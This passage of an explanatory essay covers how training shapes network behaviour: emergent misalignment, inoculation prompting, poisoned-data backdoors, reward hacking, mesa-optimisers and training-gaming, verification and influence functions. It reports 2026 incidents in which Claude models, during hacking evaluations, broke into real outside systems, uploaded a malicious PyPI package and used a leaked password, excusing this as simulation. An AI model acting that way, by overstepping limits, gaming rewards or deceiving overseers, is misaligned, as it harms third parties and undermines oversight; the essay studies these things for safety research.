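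*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Erosion probably plays some part, but by itself it does not readily explain why the educational examples did no damage. Related experiments fit the idea of a character better. Nief and colleagues cite one in which models that learned outdated names for birds sometimes spoke like people of an earlier century, a change that has little to do with safety training. They also cite work that found emergent misalignment across several model families and sizes.

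None of these explanations would have let anyone calculate the 20% beforehand. In principle, the gradients determine how a training step on one coding example changes the model's answer to a question on a topic such as world politics. But computing that influence requires the model, the examples and the question, and someone has to suspect that the question is worth asking.

### The same examples under a different instruction

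If the effect depends on what the examples imply, then changing the instruction that accompanies them should change what the model learns. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea. Tan and colleagues introduced one version in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They fine-tuned models on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", then removed the prompt after training. The models showed almost no broad misalignment under ordinary conditions.

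A plausible reason is that an example changes the model less when the model already gives it a high probability. The slope of a language model's loss with respect to the score of the correct token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose the model gives a harmful continuation a probability of 0.01 under an ordinary instruction and 0.9 under an instruction that asks for harm. The slope shrinks from −0.99 to −0.1, so the example pushes the model towards harm only about a tenth as strongly under the second instruction.

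Wichers and colleagues ran a test with harmless traits in a second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). The training favoured answers that were both playful and brief. When trained with a neutral instruction, the model picked up both traits. When trained with an instruction to be brief, it became almost as playful, but hardly any briefer once the instruction was removed. They also found that inoculation tends to work better when the prompt is better at drawing out the unwanted trait, as expected from the argument about slopes.

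That is also a practical weakness. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts of this kind often failed to elicit misaligned answers, perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests. The authors wrote ten versions of one prompt and chose "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

Inoculated models still learn the trait. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back, and so, to some degree, did prompts that merely mentioned writing code, including "You write secure code". The training had tied the behaviour to a condition broader than the exact words of the inoculation. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don’t Inoculate Everything* recommends adding the prompt only to the examples that contain the unwanted trait. In two tests with harmful advice, this gave lower estimates of broad misalignment than inoculating all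 the data. Even with as little as 1% unique clean data, repeated during training, the method substantially reduced how often the trait appeared without the prompt. However, in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean, contrasting data to poisoned data that have little effect alone can give small models a backdoor, a behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off.

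### Learning to exploit flawed tasks

Researchers put the flaws in the insecure code on purpose, but developers can produce a similar effect by accident if they train a model on tasks with faulty scoring. For example, a model may learn to make a program pass its tests without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model which learned to exploit flawed coding tasks also became more deceptive and more prone to sabotage in other situations. When the training instructions permitted such exploits, the model still used them but misbehaved much less in other situations. In the insecure code experiments, a legitimate request for the flaws also prevented the wider effect.

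In September 2026, Anthropic published a further comparison, which used a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. The model could complete its task only by breaking into the simulated site. The researchers kept the break-in technically easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. Eight ordinary Claude models never carried out the attack. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers had trained on tasks that encourage reward hacking, did so in 38% of runs. Since Opus 4.8 itself was among the eight, the extra training is the most likely cause of the difference.

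### The 2026 incidents

The same assessment covers four real incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models had to find a hidden piece of text on a practice target. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

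In controlled experiments, researchers find the effects they thought to test for. The incidents involved a combination that Anthropic had never tried: a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic had not predicted misbehaviour this severe from its checks before release.

Anthropic first described three of the cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It regarded them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they could see was a simulation. It has since withdrawn that explanation and concedes that it relied too heavily on the models' own statements. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had drawn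 that conclusion in about 1% of its steps during the incident.

Researchers can experiment on an incident afterwards by editing the record and letting the model continue from there. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, more signs that the network was real made it far more likely to write that the target might be real, but no less likely to proceed. Telling it bluntly that the server was live on the public internet stopped the upload by that route. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, and 40% when it came three steps earlier.

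Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company with nearly the same name as its practice target, responded differently. It had already identified the company as real, and more evidence of this did not change its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which it accessed the company's site from 69% to 23%. The two models did similar harm in similar tests, apparently for different reasons.

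These edits show what the behaviour depends on when it occurs, but not which part of training produced it. Anthropic searched for the cause and found no single one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website was only a simulation. The websites in those episodes were in fact simulated, and many of the tasks had flaws that blocked the intended solution. These episodes may be where the behaviour began, but it became rarer as training went on, which would be unexpected if the reward had been reinforcing it. Milder forms of biased reasoning occurred in 2% to 4% of episodes across several models, but these rates did not correspond to how the models behaved in later tests.

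In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The three models differ in their mix of training tasks and in much else, so the improvement could have many causes. The test is also imperfect, because a model that dismissed the simulated internet as fake was right.

The closest thing to a controlled experiment used a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning. Anthropic continued training it with additional tasks that reward a model for respecting limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same copy without those tasks, averaged about 4.1. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

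Because both models share most of their history, this comparison is much more informative than one between different generations. But it compares only two training runs, so some of the gap may be chance. It also tests a remedy for the biased reasoning, not its original cause, because the copy already reasoned that way, with an average of about 5.2, before the two runs separated. To find the cause, Anthropic would have to repeat the earlier training several times, removing a different ingredient each time, and its assessment reports no such experiment.

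## Arguments about whether a simple rule explains a complex system

People draw different conclusions from cases like the 2026 break-ins, which Anthropic could not trace to a single cause in training. Some think a fitted function has no understanding or goals to explain. Others expect a mathematical theory of training, or look for the explanation in the training data. Others think knowing the training rule tells us very little about what it produces.

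### Only curve fitting

Training adjusts a function until it fits examples. Some conclude that the result is a fitted curve and that it is a mistake to ask what it understands or wants. Mind Matters' *Fearing the Terminator* (2025) suggests that people will worry less about AI once they see that text generators "not only do not think but in fact cannot think".

More careful versions of the argument specify what a system cannot learn by fitting data. In a 2018 interview, the computer scientist Judea Pearl dismissed the achievements of deep learning as curve fitting, because correlations alone do not show what would happen if someone intervened. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the words refer to. In their thought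 experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate their messages. When a bear attacks one islander and she asks how to defend herself with sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer because it has never connected the words with objects.

The description of training is correct, but it doesn't establish what a network has learned. For example, the curve y = x² passes through four points at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and so does the curve y = x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). Only the first is the law that produced the points, and at x = 4 it gives 16 while the second gives 40. Likewise, the modular-addition networks described earlier were trained only to fit pairs of numbers, and some of them learned a trigonometric method that works on new pairs.

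Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related point in *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the phrase to calling humans "just biochemistry". A computer stores a picture of a flower as ones and zeros, but the picture is not about numbers. Inferring that a whole has a property because its parts do is a fallacy of composition. This reply rebuts one argument against AI having understanding and goals, but it doesn't show that any particular model has them, since a pocket calculator is also made of mathematics.

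Pearl's version predicts that a system that only fits correlations should fail when asked about interventions unlike any in its data, so reliable forecasts of truly new experiments would count against it. The Texas experiment is already evidence against the claim that models hold no internal representation of what they write about, because swapping one state's features for another's changed the capital the model named. But some people would deny that a model understands anything, no matter what it did. Their claim is then about the meaning of "understand" or the presence of experience, and it gives no reason to worry less, since the CoinRun agent ran past the coin whether or not we call that a goal.

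### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is already emerging, and proposed calling it "learning mechanics". During training, gradients move a model through the space of possible weights, much as forces move a body. The researchers want the theory to describe networks the way physics describes a gas, with a few quantities such as pressure rather than the motion of every molecule.

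Proponents of the theory want it to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. In practice, they would start from the equations of training and derive numbers that an experiment could contradict. They would also tell developers how to set learning rates and choose data with less trial and error, and state where the theory fails, which they expect to include many small or hand-built networks.

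People who argue that simple rules explain complex systems can point to the linear scaling rule as a modest example. If developers double both the batch size and the learning rate, and halve the number of steps, training follows nearly the same path. Two steps at learning rate η, on batches with gradients g₁ and g₂, move the weights by −η(g₁ + g₂). One step on the combined batch at twice the rate moves them by −2η × ½(g₁ + g₂), which is the same. The argument assumes that the first small step hardly changes the second gradient. For Adam, theorists derive a different rule, in which the learning rate doubles when the batch size quadruples. Developers can apply either rule without knowing what the model is learning.

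Simon and colleagues also point to patterns that recur in very different systems. Image generators with different architectures, given the same random noise, produce nearly identical pictures. If so many architectural details make no difference, a theory can leave them out. But they concede that how similar networks' internal representations appear depends heavily on the measure used.

They reply to several kinds of sceptic:

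- To those who say that decades of work have produced no theory, they answer that large networks worth measuring are recent and that major sciences usually took decades too.
- To those who find the solvable models too primitive, they answer that a theory of one part can be useful before anyone understands the whole, as with transferring learning rates from narrow to wide models.
- To those who expect AI to find the theory first, they answer that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI, and that people who want to oversee AI need a theory they can follow.

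The second half of that last answer seems the stronger, because it holds whoever finds the theory.

Simon and colleagues say that the theory should not try to describe everything and will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. To illustrate, they invite the reader to write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixel values. They also cannot yet explain why Adam and Muon outperform plain stochastic gradient descent on language models.

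"There will be a theory" is a forecast, and no single experiment can refute it. But the programme can be tested well on the exponents of scaling laws, which no framework can yet reliably calculate from first principles in realistic settings. Simon and colleagues expect solutions to this and nine other open questions within a decade. Failure to calculate the exponents by then would be evidence against their forecast, as would needing a new law for every small change to a network.

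### Data and short programs

Some sceptics say that researchers need a theory of data rather than a theory of training. Much the same rule trains image classifiers and chatbots, so the difference between them must come largely from their training data. A theorem supports part of this argument. If every way of labelling the unseen inputs is equally likely, as many labellings contradict any given prediction as agree with it, so no learner can beat guessing on average. Deep learning must therefore depend on regularities in the data people use, such as the way sentences and images consist of parts made of smaller parts.

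A rough count of information supports the same conclusion. Suppose the code for training DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up a megabyte. The model's 33 trillion training tokens, at about four bytes of text each, take up about 130 million megabytes. The code, the data and the random seed together determine the weights, apart from rounding effects that vary with the hardware. The seed is a short number, so nearly all the information in the weights that is not in the code must come from the data. The full recipe for the model includes this data, so it is enormous even though the training rule is simple.

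A bolder version adds that training favours short programs. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that considers every program that reproduces the data so far and weights each one by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its length in bits. For the four points above, "square the number" would count for more than the longer formula, so the learner would favour 16. No computer can do this exactly, because no general method can tell which programs will never finish. Supporters of the bolder version claim that gradient descent is a workable approximation of this learner. They cite measurements showing that small networks favour simple functions, and dissected networks that build complex detectors from reusable parts. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes an image network whose car detector checks for wheels below the body.

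The parity task is a serious problem for this view. A program of a line or two can compute the parity of some chosen bits, yet gradient-based training on 30 bits did no better than guessing. Besides being short, a program has to be one that training can reach through small changes that each lower the loss. The data alone do not determine the outcome either, since the Clock and Pizza networks had the same training set. Simon and colleagues answer that the field needs both a theory of structure in data and a theory of how a network learns it, which seems right. A version of the view that credits only data and simplicity would face a further problem if changing the optimiser alone produced models that were equally simple and fitted equally well but behaved very differently on new inputs.

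### Grown rather than designed

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, says AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from his co-founder Chris Olah. Developers choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but they do not choose the system's internal mechanisms. The Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg makes the same comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025), asking how a gardener who has watered and weeded a tomato plant would know how it works.

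In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have stated exactly what every number in it meant. Many current language models, however, contain a component called SwiGLU, which researchers found by trying out variants. *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* quotes the explanation given in the paper that introduced it: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Since then, the models' capabilities have grown faster than researchers' understanding of them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that developers still did not know exactly how their newest models think.

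Supporters of learning mechanics accept most of this. In a conversation with Imbue, an AI company that supported the work, Kunin said that engineers design a bridge directly, but when they train a network they design the process that produces it. Kunin wants a theory that connects the design of that process to the finished network, while Amodei puts his hopes in examining the finished model. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that either approach will be ready in time.

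The behaviour of a "grown" AI can still be explained, as one example shows. Many language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce examined which internal activations were strong when Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, gave this answer. Some of the strongest were usually associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the demonstration but noted that finding the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial.

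The claim that the training rule tells us little about the trained network does not hold for every network. For deep linear networks, the whole course of training can be worked out from the rule, the data and the starting weights. The claim matters most for large language models, and there it would be weakened if someone used the training recipe alone to predict a specific, surprising behaviour before training. Emergent misalignment does not provide such a case, because every explanation of it came after the experiment.

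### What a simple rule implies

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on (1) or off (0), that all update at once by the same rule. Here are two rules:

- Rule 90 turns a cell on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on.
- Rule 30 turns a cell on if either its left neighbour was on, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was, but not both.

Starting from a single cell that is on, Rule 30 gives 111, then 11001, then 1101111. The middle cell goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, with no obvious pattern. Rule 90 also produces an intricate picture, but one can work out whether a given cell is on after a million steps from the binary digits of two numbers, without running the steps. This works because Rule 90 is linear in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

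The length of a rule therefore doesn't show how complicated its results will look or whether anyone can predict them without running it. For example, a formula gives the weights of a deep linear network at any time during training, but nobody has one for a language model. The comparison with automata is limited, however, because one sentence can completely describe the Rule 30 picture, whereas a language model's recipe includes trillions of tokens.

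The physicist Philip Anderson argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that even if everything obeys a few known laws, we would not necessarily be able to reconstruct the world from them. For example, he contrasted ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule that flips into its mirror image and back some 30 billion times a second, with sugar molecules made by living things, which keep one handedness. The relevant laws favour neither handedness, so the one we find depends on history. In the two-weight model from the first section, the solutions (1.73, 1.73) and (−1.73, −1.73) are likewise equally good and the update rule treats them alike, so the starting weights determine which one is reached.

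A simple rule can still explain some general features of a complex system. A biologist could not deduce the peacock from natural selection, but natural selection does explain why so many species have about as many females as males. If females became scarce, each would have more offspring on average than each male, so parents inclined to have daughters would have more grandchildren, and the ratio would move back towards equality. This argument does not depend on the details of the species. The limit of 2/η on the sharpness is similar, because it holds across many architectures but cannot be used to work out what the network has learned.

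### What counts as an explanation

People who disagree about whether the rule explains a model often want different things from an explanation. Some want a derivation, which is possible in principle, since running the same code on the same data with the same seed produces the same weights. But the resulting model is just as puzzling as the original. Others want a prediction, and researchers can use scaling laws to forecast the loss of a large run without deriving it. Researchers neither derived nor predicted the 9.11 finding, but they learned from it what to change.

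In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. For the addition network they look like this:

| Level | Question | Answer for the addition network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | What does it compute? | Sums modulo 113 |
| Algorithm | By what method? | Numbers as angles on several circles |
| Implementation | What carries out the method? | Matrix multiplications on a chip |

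Gradient descent does not appear in this table because how the system came to be is a separate question. Simon and colleagues draw a rough parallel between Marr's levels and their own division of the field into physics (learning mechanics), biology (mechanistic interpretability) and psychology (the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals).

Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, and an answer about quantum fields would be true but useless. They say the same of gradient descent as an answer to why an AI did something unexpected. That is fair, but lower levels can still be indispensable. Simon remarked in the Imbue conversation that it is very hard to explain thought from quantum physics, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic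 physics. The lower level was also the useful one in the one-step calculation for subliminal learning, because the meaning of the numbers gave no hint that they carried a preference for owls.

### The comparison with natural selection

Yudkowsky and Soares also use evolution to argue that training will give AI systems aims that nobody intended. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* begins with squirrels. Those that hid nuts survived more winters, so selection produced an urge to hide nuts, which was much easier to find than a plan to reproduce. The squirrels didn't need to know about winter or genes. Likewise, humans came to like sweet food because it was usually nutritious, and they still liked it when factories began to make sweets. Gradient descent also reinforces whatever mechanism most readily improves the score. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that chatbots acquired a drive to flatter in this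 way, because users rewarded flattery during training.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* acknowledges large differences between natural selection and gradient descent. Selection had to fit what it learned into about 750 megabytes of DNA, while gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights would fill about 800 gigabytes even at four bits each. The paper argues that because DNA holds so little, it was simpler for selection to make some people really honest than to give them a complete guide to lying. Gradient descent is less limited by space, so the paper expects it to be worse at producing honest minds.

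Critics dispute the comparison between gradient descent and natural selection. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* says that selection shaped the brain's architecture and how it learns, which AI developers choose by hand, so training would correspond to learning within one lifetime. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, replies that people do not learn from a whole internet of text in one separate phase. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* instead compares training with breeding, where someone chooses the traits. Breeders have more control than nature, but breeding for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

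In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope disputes an inference from human evolution to AI. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour does not keep up, as human abilities leapt ahead of anything selection had prepared for. Pope attributes the human leap to a flaw in evolution: nearly everything a brain learned was lost when its owner died, until culture allowed people to pass it on. Pope argues that AI development lacks this flaw, because developers already put their computation into one long training run that keeps what it learns. In "AI is easy to control" (2023), Nora Belrose and Pope added that developers can read and change every weight in a network, which evolution could never do with a brain.

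The analogy between evolution and gradient descent shows that a process which selects for one thing can produce a mind that pursues another. One example is enough to show this, and CoinRun is a closer one than evolution. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist defends evolution as our only example of an outer process that produced a general intelligence. But the analogy cannot show how often such a mismatch happens, because nobody can estimate a rate from one example.

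*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique from the company Mechanize, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not rest on evidence. The objection has some force, because they reach the same pessimistic conclusion from both the similarities and the differences between evolution and training. A fair test would be whether models keep their intended aims in situations very unlike training, where they could easily get away with abandoning them. If several generations of models, trained in different ways, kept their aims, the analogy would look like a poor guide.

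### Optimisers that training produces

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues based an argument about networks on the worry about evolution. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and a network it trains might be another, which they call a mesa-optimiser.

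Training might favour a network that searches for good responses over one that stores them. In noughts and crosses, a table with the best move for every position needs several thousand entries, but a program that looks ahead and picks a winning line takes a few lines of code. For chess, no computer could hold the table. The more varied the situations a network faces, the more it gains from a general search compared with stored responses. A preference for simple programs would also favour search.

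Training checks only behaviour, so a system can end up with any internal objective that leads to good results on the training data, even one that conflicts with the intended objective in other situations. *Genes did misalignment first* gives human minds as the example. People want sex, which used to spread their genes, but contraception lets them have sex without reproducing. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which a system understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training will not change its objective.

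A literal learned optimiser may already exist in a harmless form. The small transformers that learned linear regression appear to run something like gradient descent on the examples in their prompt, with an objective that matches the one they were trained on. But the CoinRun agent could do everything it did through a habit of running right, without any search, so an unintended aim is not evidence of an internal optimiser. Researchers could get that evidence by examining a system's internals and finding a search whose objective they could change, with the plans changing to match. The argument would lose much of its support if capable planning systems repeatedly turned out to work by stored habits.

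A related argument is that many objectives besides the intended one fit the training data, so training will probably find a wrong one. Belrose and Pope replied in 2024 that, by the same reasoning, networks should always fail on new data, because the great majority of functions that fit the training set fail elsewhere. The outcome depends on how readily training reaches each solution, not on how many solutions there are. Their reply refutes the counting argument but doesn't establish which objectives training reaches most readily.

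### Whether agents pursue reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes the simple guess that a reinforcement learning agent trained on reward will want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. A reward optimiser trained to get pizza, for example, would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner argues that training will not normally produce such agents, because reward only determines how the weights change, and the agent need not represent or seek it.

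A reward can affect training only if the agent receives it. Suppose an agent can earn 1 by doing its task or 10 by tampering with the scorer, and at the start it tampers once in a billion episodes. In a run of a million episodes, the chance that it ever tampers is about 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of runs, the reward of 10 never enters a gradient, so its size makes no difference. If the agent instead starts by tampering once in a thousand episodes, it will soon collect the larger reward, and training will make it tamper more often.

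In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly from the rewards it has received. Some other systems search for actions that score highly under a model of the reward, and these do optimise reward in a plain sense. Language models raise a further difficulty because they are trained on text about reward and scoring before reinforcement learning begins, so they could aim for reward without first finding it by chance.

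Many people think reward hacking refutes Turner's claim. Turner replies on his site, TurnTrout, that reward hacking nearly always means finding an unintended solution, which differs from seeking reward for its own sake. The two are hard to tell apart when training has rewarded the trick. Researchers could separate them by telling a model, truthfully, that the scorer now rewards something new and useless. A model that had only learned certain tricks would keep using them. If models reliably dropped both the tricks and the task to do the useless thing, that would be strong evidence against Turner's claim.

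## What can be predicted, checked and controlled

A convex function is strictly convex if its graph has no straight stretches. Such a function has at most one minimum, because if two points shared the lowest value, the points between them would be lower still. A strictly convex objective therefore determines the answer, and getting a different answer requires changing the objective. In the section on convex problems, every careful run of the two-input model with the penalty 0.05(w₁² + w₂²) reached w₁ = w₂ ≈ 0.952. Tripling the penalty on w₂ moves the answer to about (1.40, 0.47), wherever the run starts.

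Many different solutions can satisfy a deep network's training objective, so developers also have to shape the result through the data, the architecture and the starting weights. Moving the coin during training taught the CoinRun agent to look for coins. Holding a transformer's attention constant led it to learn the Pizza algorithm instead of the Clock. In the digit experiments on subliminal learning, the starting weights determined whether the student could read digits or only guessed. None of these changes guarantees a particular result, so someone also has to check the finished model.

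### Proving that a network has a property

Verification checks whether every input in some region leads to an acceptable output. Researchers most often study local robustness, which means that a classifier keeps its answer when every pixel of a given image changes by at most a small amount. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) points out that a test covers one input at a time. The region contains far too many images to test them all. Exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, but bounds that take much less computation are often enough.

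Consider a network that computes

ReLU(2x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x)

for inputs x from −1 to 1. Its output never exceeds 1. The simplest way to look for a bound is to track intervals. Since 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, the first ReLU gives at most 3. The second gives at least 0, so the output is at most 3. This bound is loose because the first ReLU reaches 3 only at x = 1, where the second one is 1 and not 0.

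Straight lines keep track of such connections. Write z for the input to a ReLU. On the range from −1 to 3, ReLU(z) is never above ¾(z + 1), the line that joins the ends of its graph. For a range from l to u that includes zero, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l). From below, any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do. Applying the upper line to the first unit and a lower line to the second gives

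output ≤ ¾(2x + 2) − 2αx = 1.5 + (1.5 − 2α)x

Every allowed slope α gives a valid bound. With α = 0 the output is at most 3, with α = 1 it is at most 2, and with α = ¾ the x cancels and the output is at most 1.5. The slope works like the multipliers in the buyer's problem. A verifier can search for a good slope by gradient steps and stop at any step with a valid proof.

The line ¾(z + 1) and the two lower lines 0 and z enclose a triangle. Replacing each ReLU with its triangle turns the problem into a linear program, a convex relaxation like the one that allowed fractions of a packet. Each triangle depends on the range of its unit's input, so in a deeper network the verifier works through the layers in order. It then starts at the output and substitutes the lines backwards, layer by layer, until the bound depends only on the original input. For a classifier, it computes a lower bound on the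 correct class's score minus each rival's score. If all these bounds are positive, no change within the region can alter the answer.

Loose bounds in a network's early layers make the bounds in later layers looser. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin bounded some units with intervals instead of lines in two networks that classify digits. This shifted the output bounds by up to 6 in the four-layer network and by up to 792 in the six-layer one.

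### A limit on tightness

Even with the best slope, the bound in the example is 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of methods shares this looseness. They proved that no method that relaxes each layer separately can beat a certain bound, and that methods that use the dual problem have the same limit. They then computed this bound for real networks, using more than 22 years of processor time across 1,000 machines.

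The table shows three of their results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units. The last three columns are about the error when an adversary can change every pixel by the stated amount.

| Training | Change per pixel | Error on unaltered images | Error is at least | Error is at most (exact solver, one hour per problem) | Error is at most (best relaxation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
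| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.1% | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 3.3% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% |
| To make the bounds tight | 0.1 | 4.1% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% |

The best relaxation guarantees very little for the first two networks, but its bound is close to the true value for the third, because that network's training objective included the bound. The barrier therefore mainly affects people who want to check a network that somebody else trained without verification in mind.

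There are also ways around this limit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives a tighter relaxation of a single unit, and a fast method based on it beat the best result possible with triangles. Most leading tools also split the problem into cases. In the example, if 2x + 1 is at least zero, the first ReLU equals 2x + 1, and since ReLU(x) is at least x, the output is at most 1. If 2x + 1 is negative, both ReLUs are zero. One split therefore gives the exact answer. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so thirty undecided units could produce about a billion cases.

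### What verifiers have proved

An annual competition compares verification tools. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised slopes with case splitting and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108.

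Here are some of the winner's results:

| Networks | Weights | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets, small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers trained for provable robustness | not given | 27 | 11 | 22 |

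The largest network, VGG-16, was easier to verify than the transformer. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, while the designers of the transformer task had removed the easy questions beforehand. Attention is also harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU, because it multiplies values that both depend on the input.

Another tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 transformer properties. The competition accepts such a report unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the judges penalised ACT for ten answers on other tasks, so 123 seems the safer figure. The winner also received one penalty. The organisers have a long-term goal of requiring tools to supply their proofs. Until then, most of these results depend on trusting the software, unlike the €9 shopping plan, which anyone could check by adding two lines.

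Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. One classifier in the competition, trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 per pixel, correctly classifies 83.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0% of the photographs. An ordinary ResNet-18 correctly classifies over 95%, but without a proof of robustness.

The competition task closest to language uses classifiers with about 4,000 weights. Another model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The task is to prove or disprove that the classifier gives the same label to every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases. The winner proved this in 418 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs cover only the small classifier, and a counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces.

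For a whole language model, the number of possible inputs is a much bigger obstacle. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one, so verification is practical only for sets of prompts with a structure the verifier can exploit. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how to extend findings about a single input to the inputs near it, in models of GPT-2's size. A transformer repeatedly rescales its internal values, which caps the method's bounds however deep the model is. But the cap holds for every possible input, so a bound that has reached it gives no information about the input in question.

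Someone also has to write the property as a formula. This can be done for "the label stays the same", but nobody has a formula for "the advice is harmless".

### Tracing behaviour to training data

Influence functions estimate how a model would behave if some examples were removed from its training data, without retraining it. Developers can use them to investigate which examples are responsible for unwanted behaviour, because retraining the model to answer each such question would require far too much computation.

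Let L be the total training loss, w\* its minimum, H the Hessian there, and ℓ the loss on one example. If that example gets a small extra weight ε, training minimises L + εℓ instead, and at the new minimum the slopes must again be zero. A small move Δw changes the slopes of L from zero to HΔw, so HΔw + ε∇ℓ ≈ 0, and

Δw ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(w\*)

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ undoes multiplication by H, so with a single weight it is the same as dividing by the curvature. For a quantity f that depends on the weights, such as the probability of a given answer, the predicted change is −ε∇f·H⁻¹∇ℓ. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1.

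The one-weight model with two examples (x = 2 with target 6, and x = 1 with target 2) has its minimum at w = 2.8. The total curvature there is 5 and the second example's slope is 0.8. The formula predicts that removing this example raises w by 0.8/5 = 0.16, to 2.96. Retraining without it gives 3. The prediction is too low because removing the example also lowers the curvature from 5 to 4. If the example loses only 1% of its weight, the predicted and true changes are both 0.0016.

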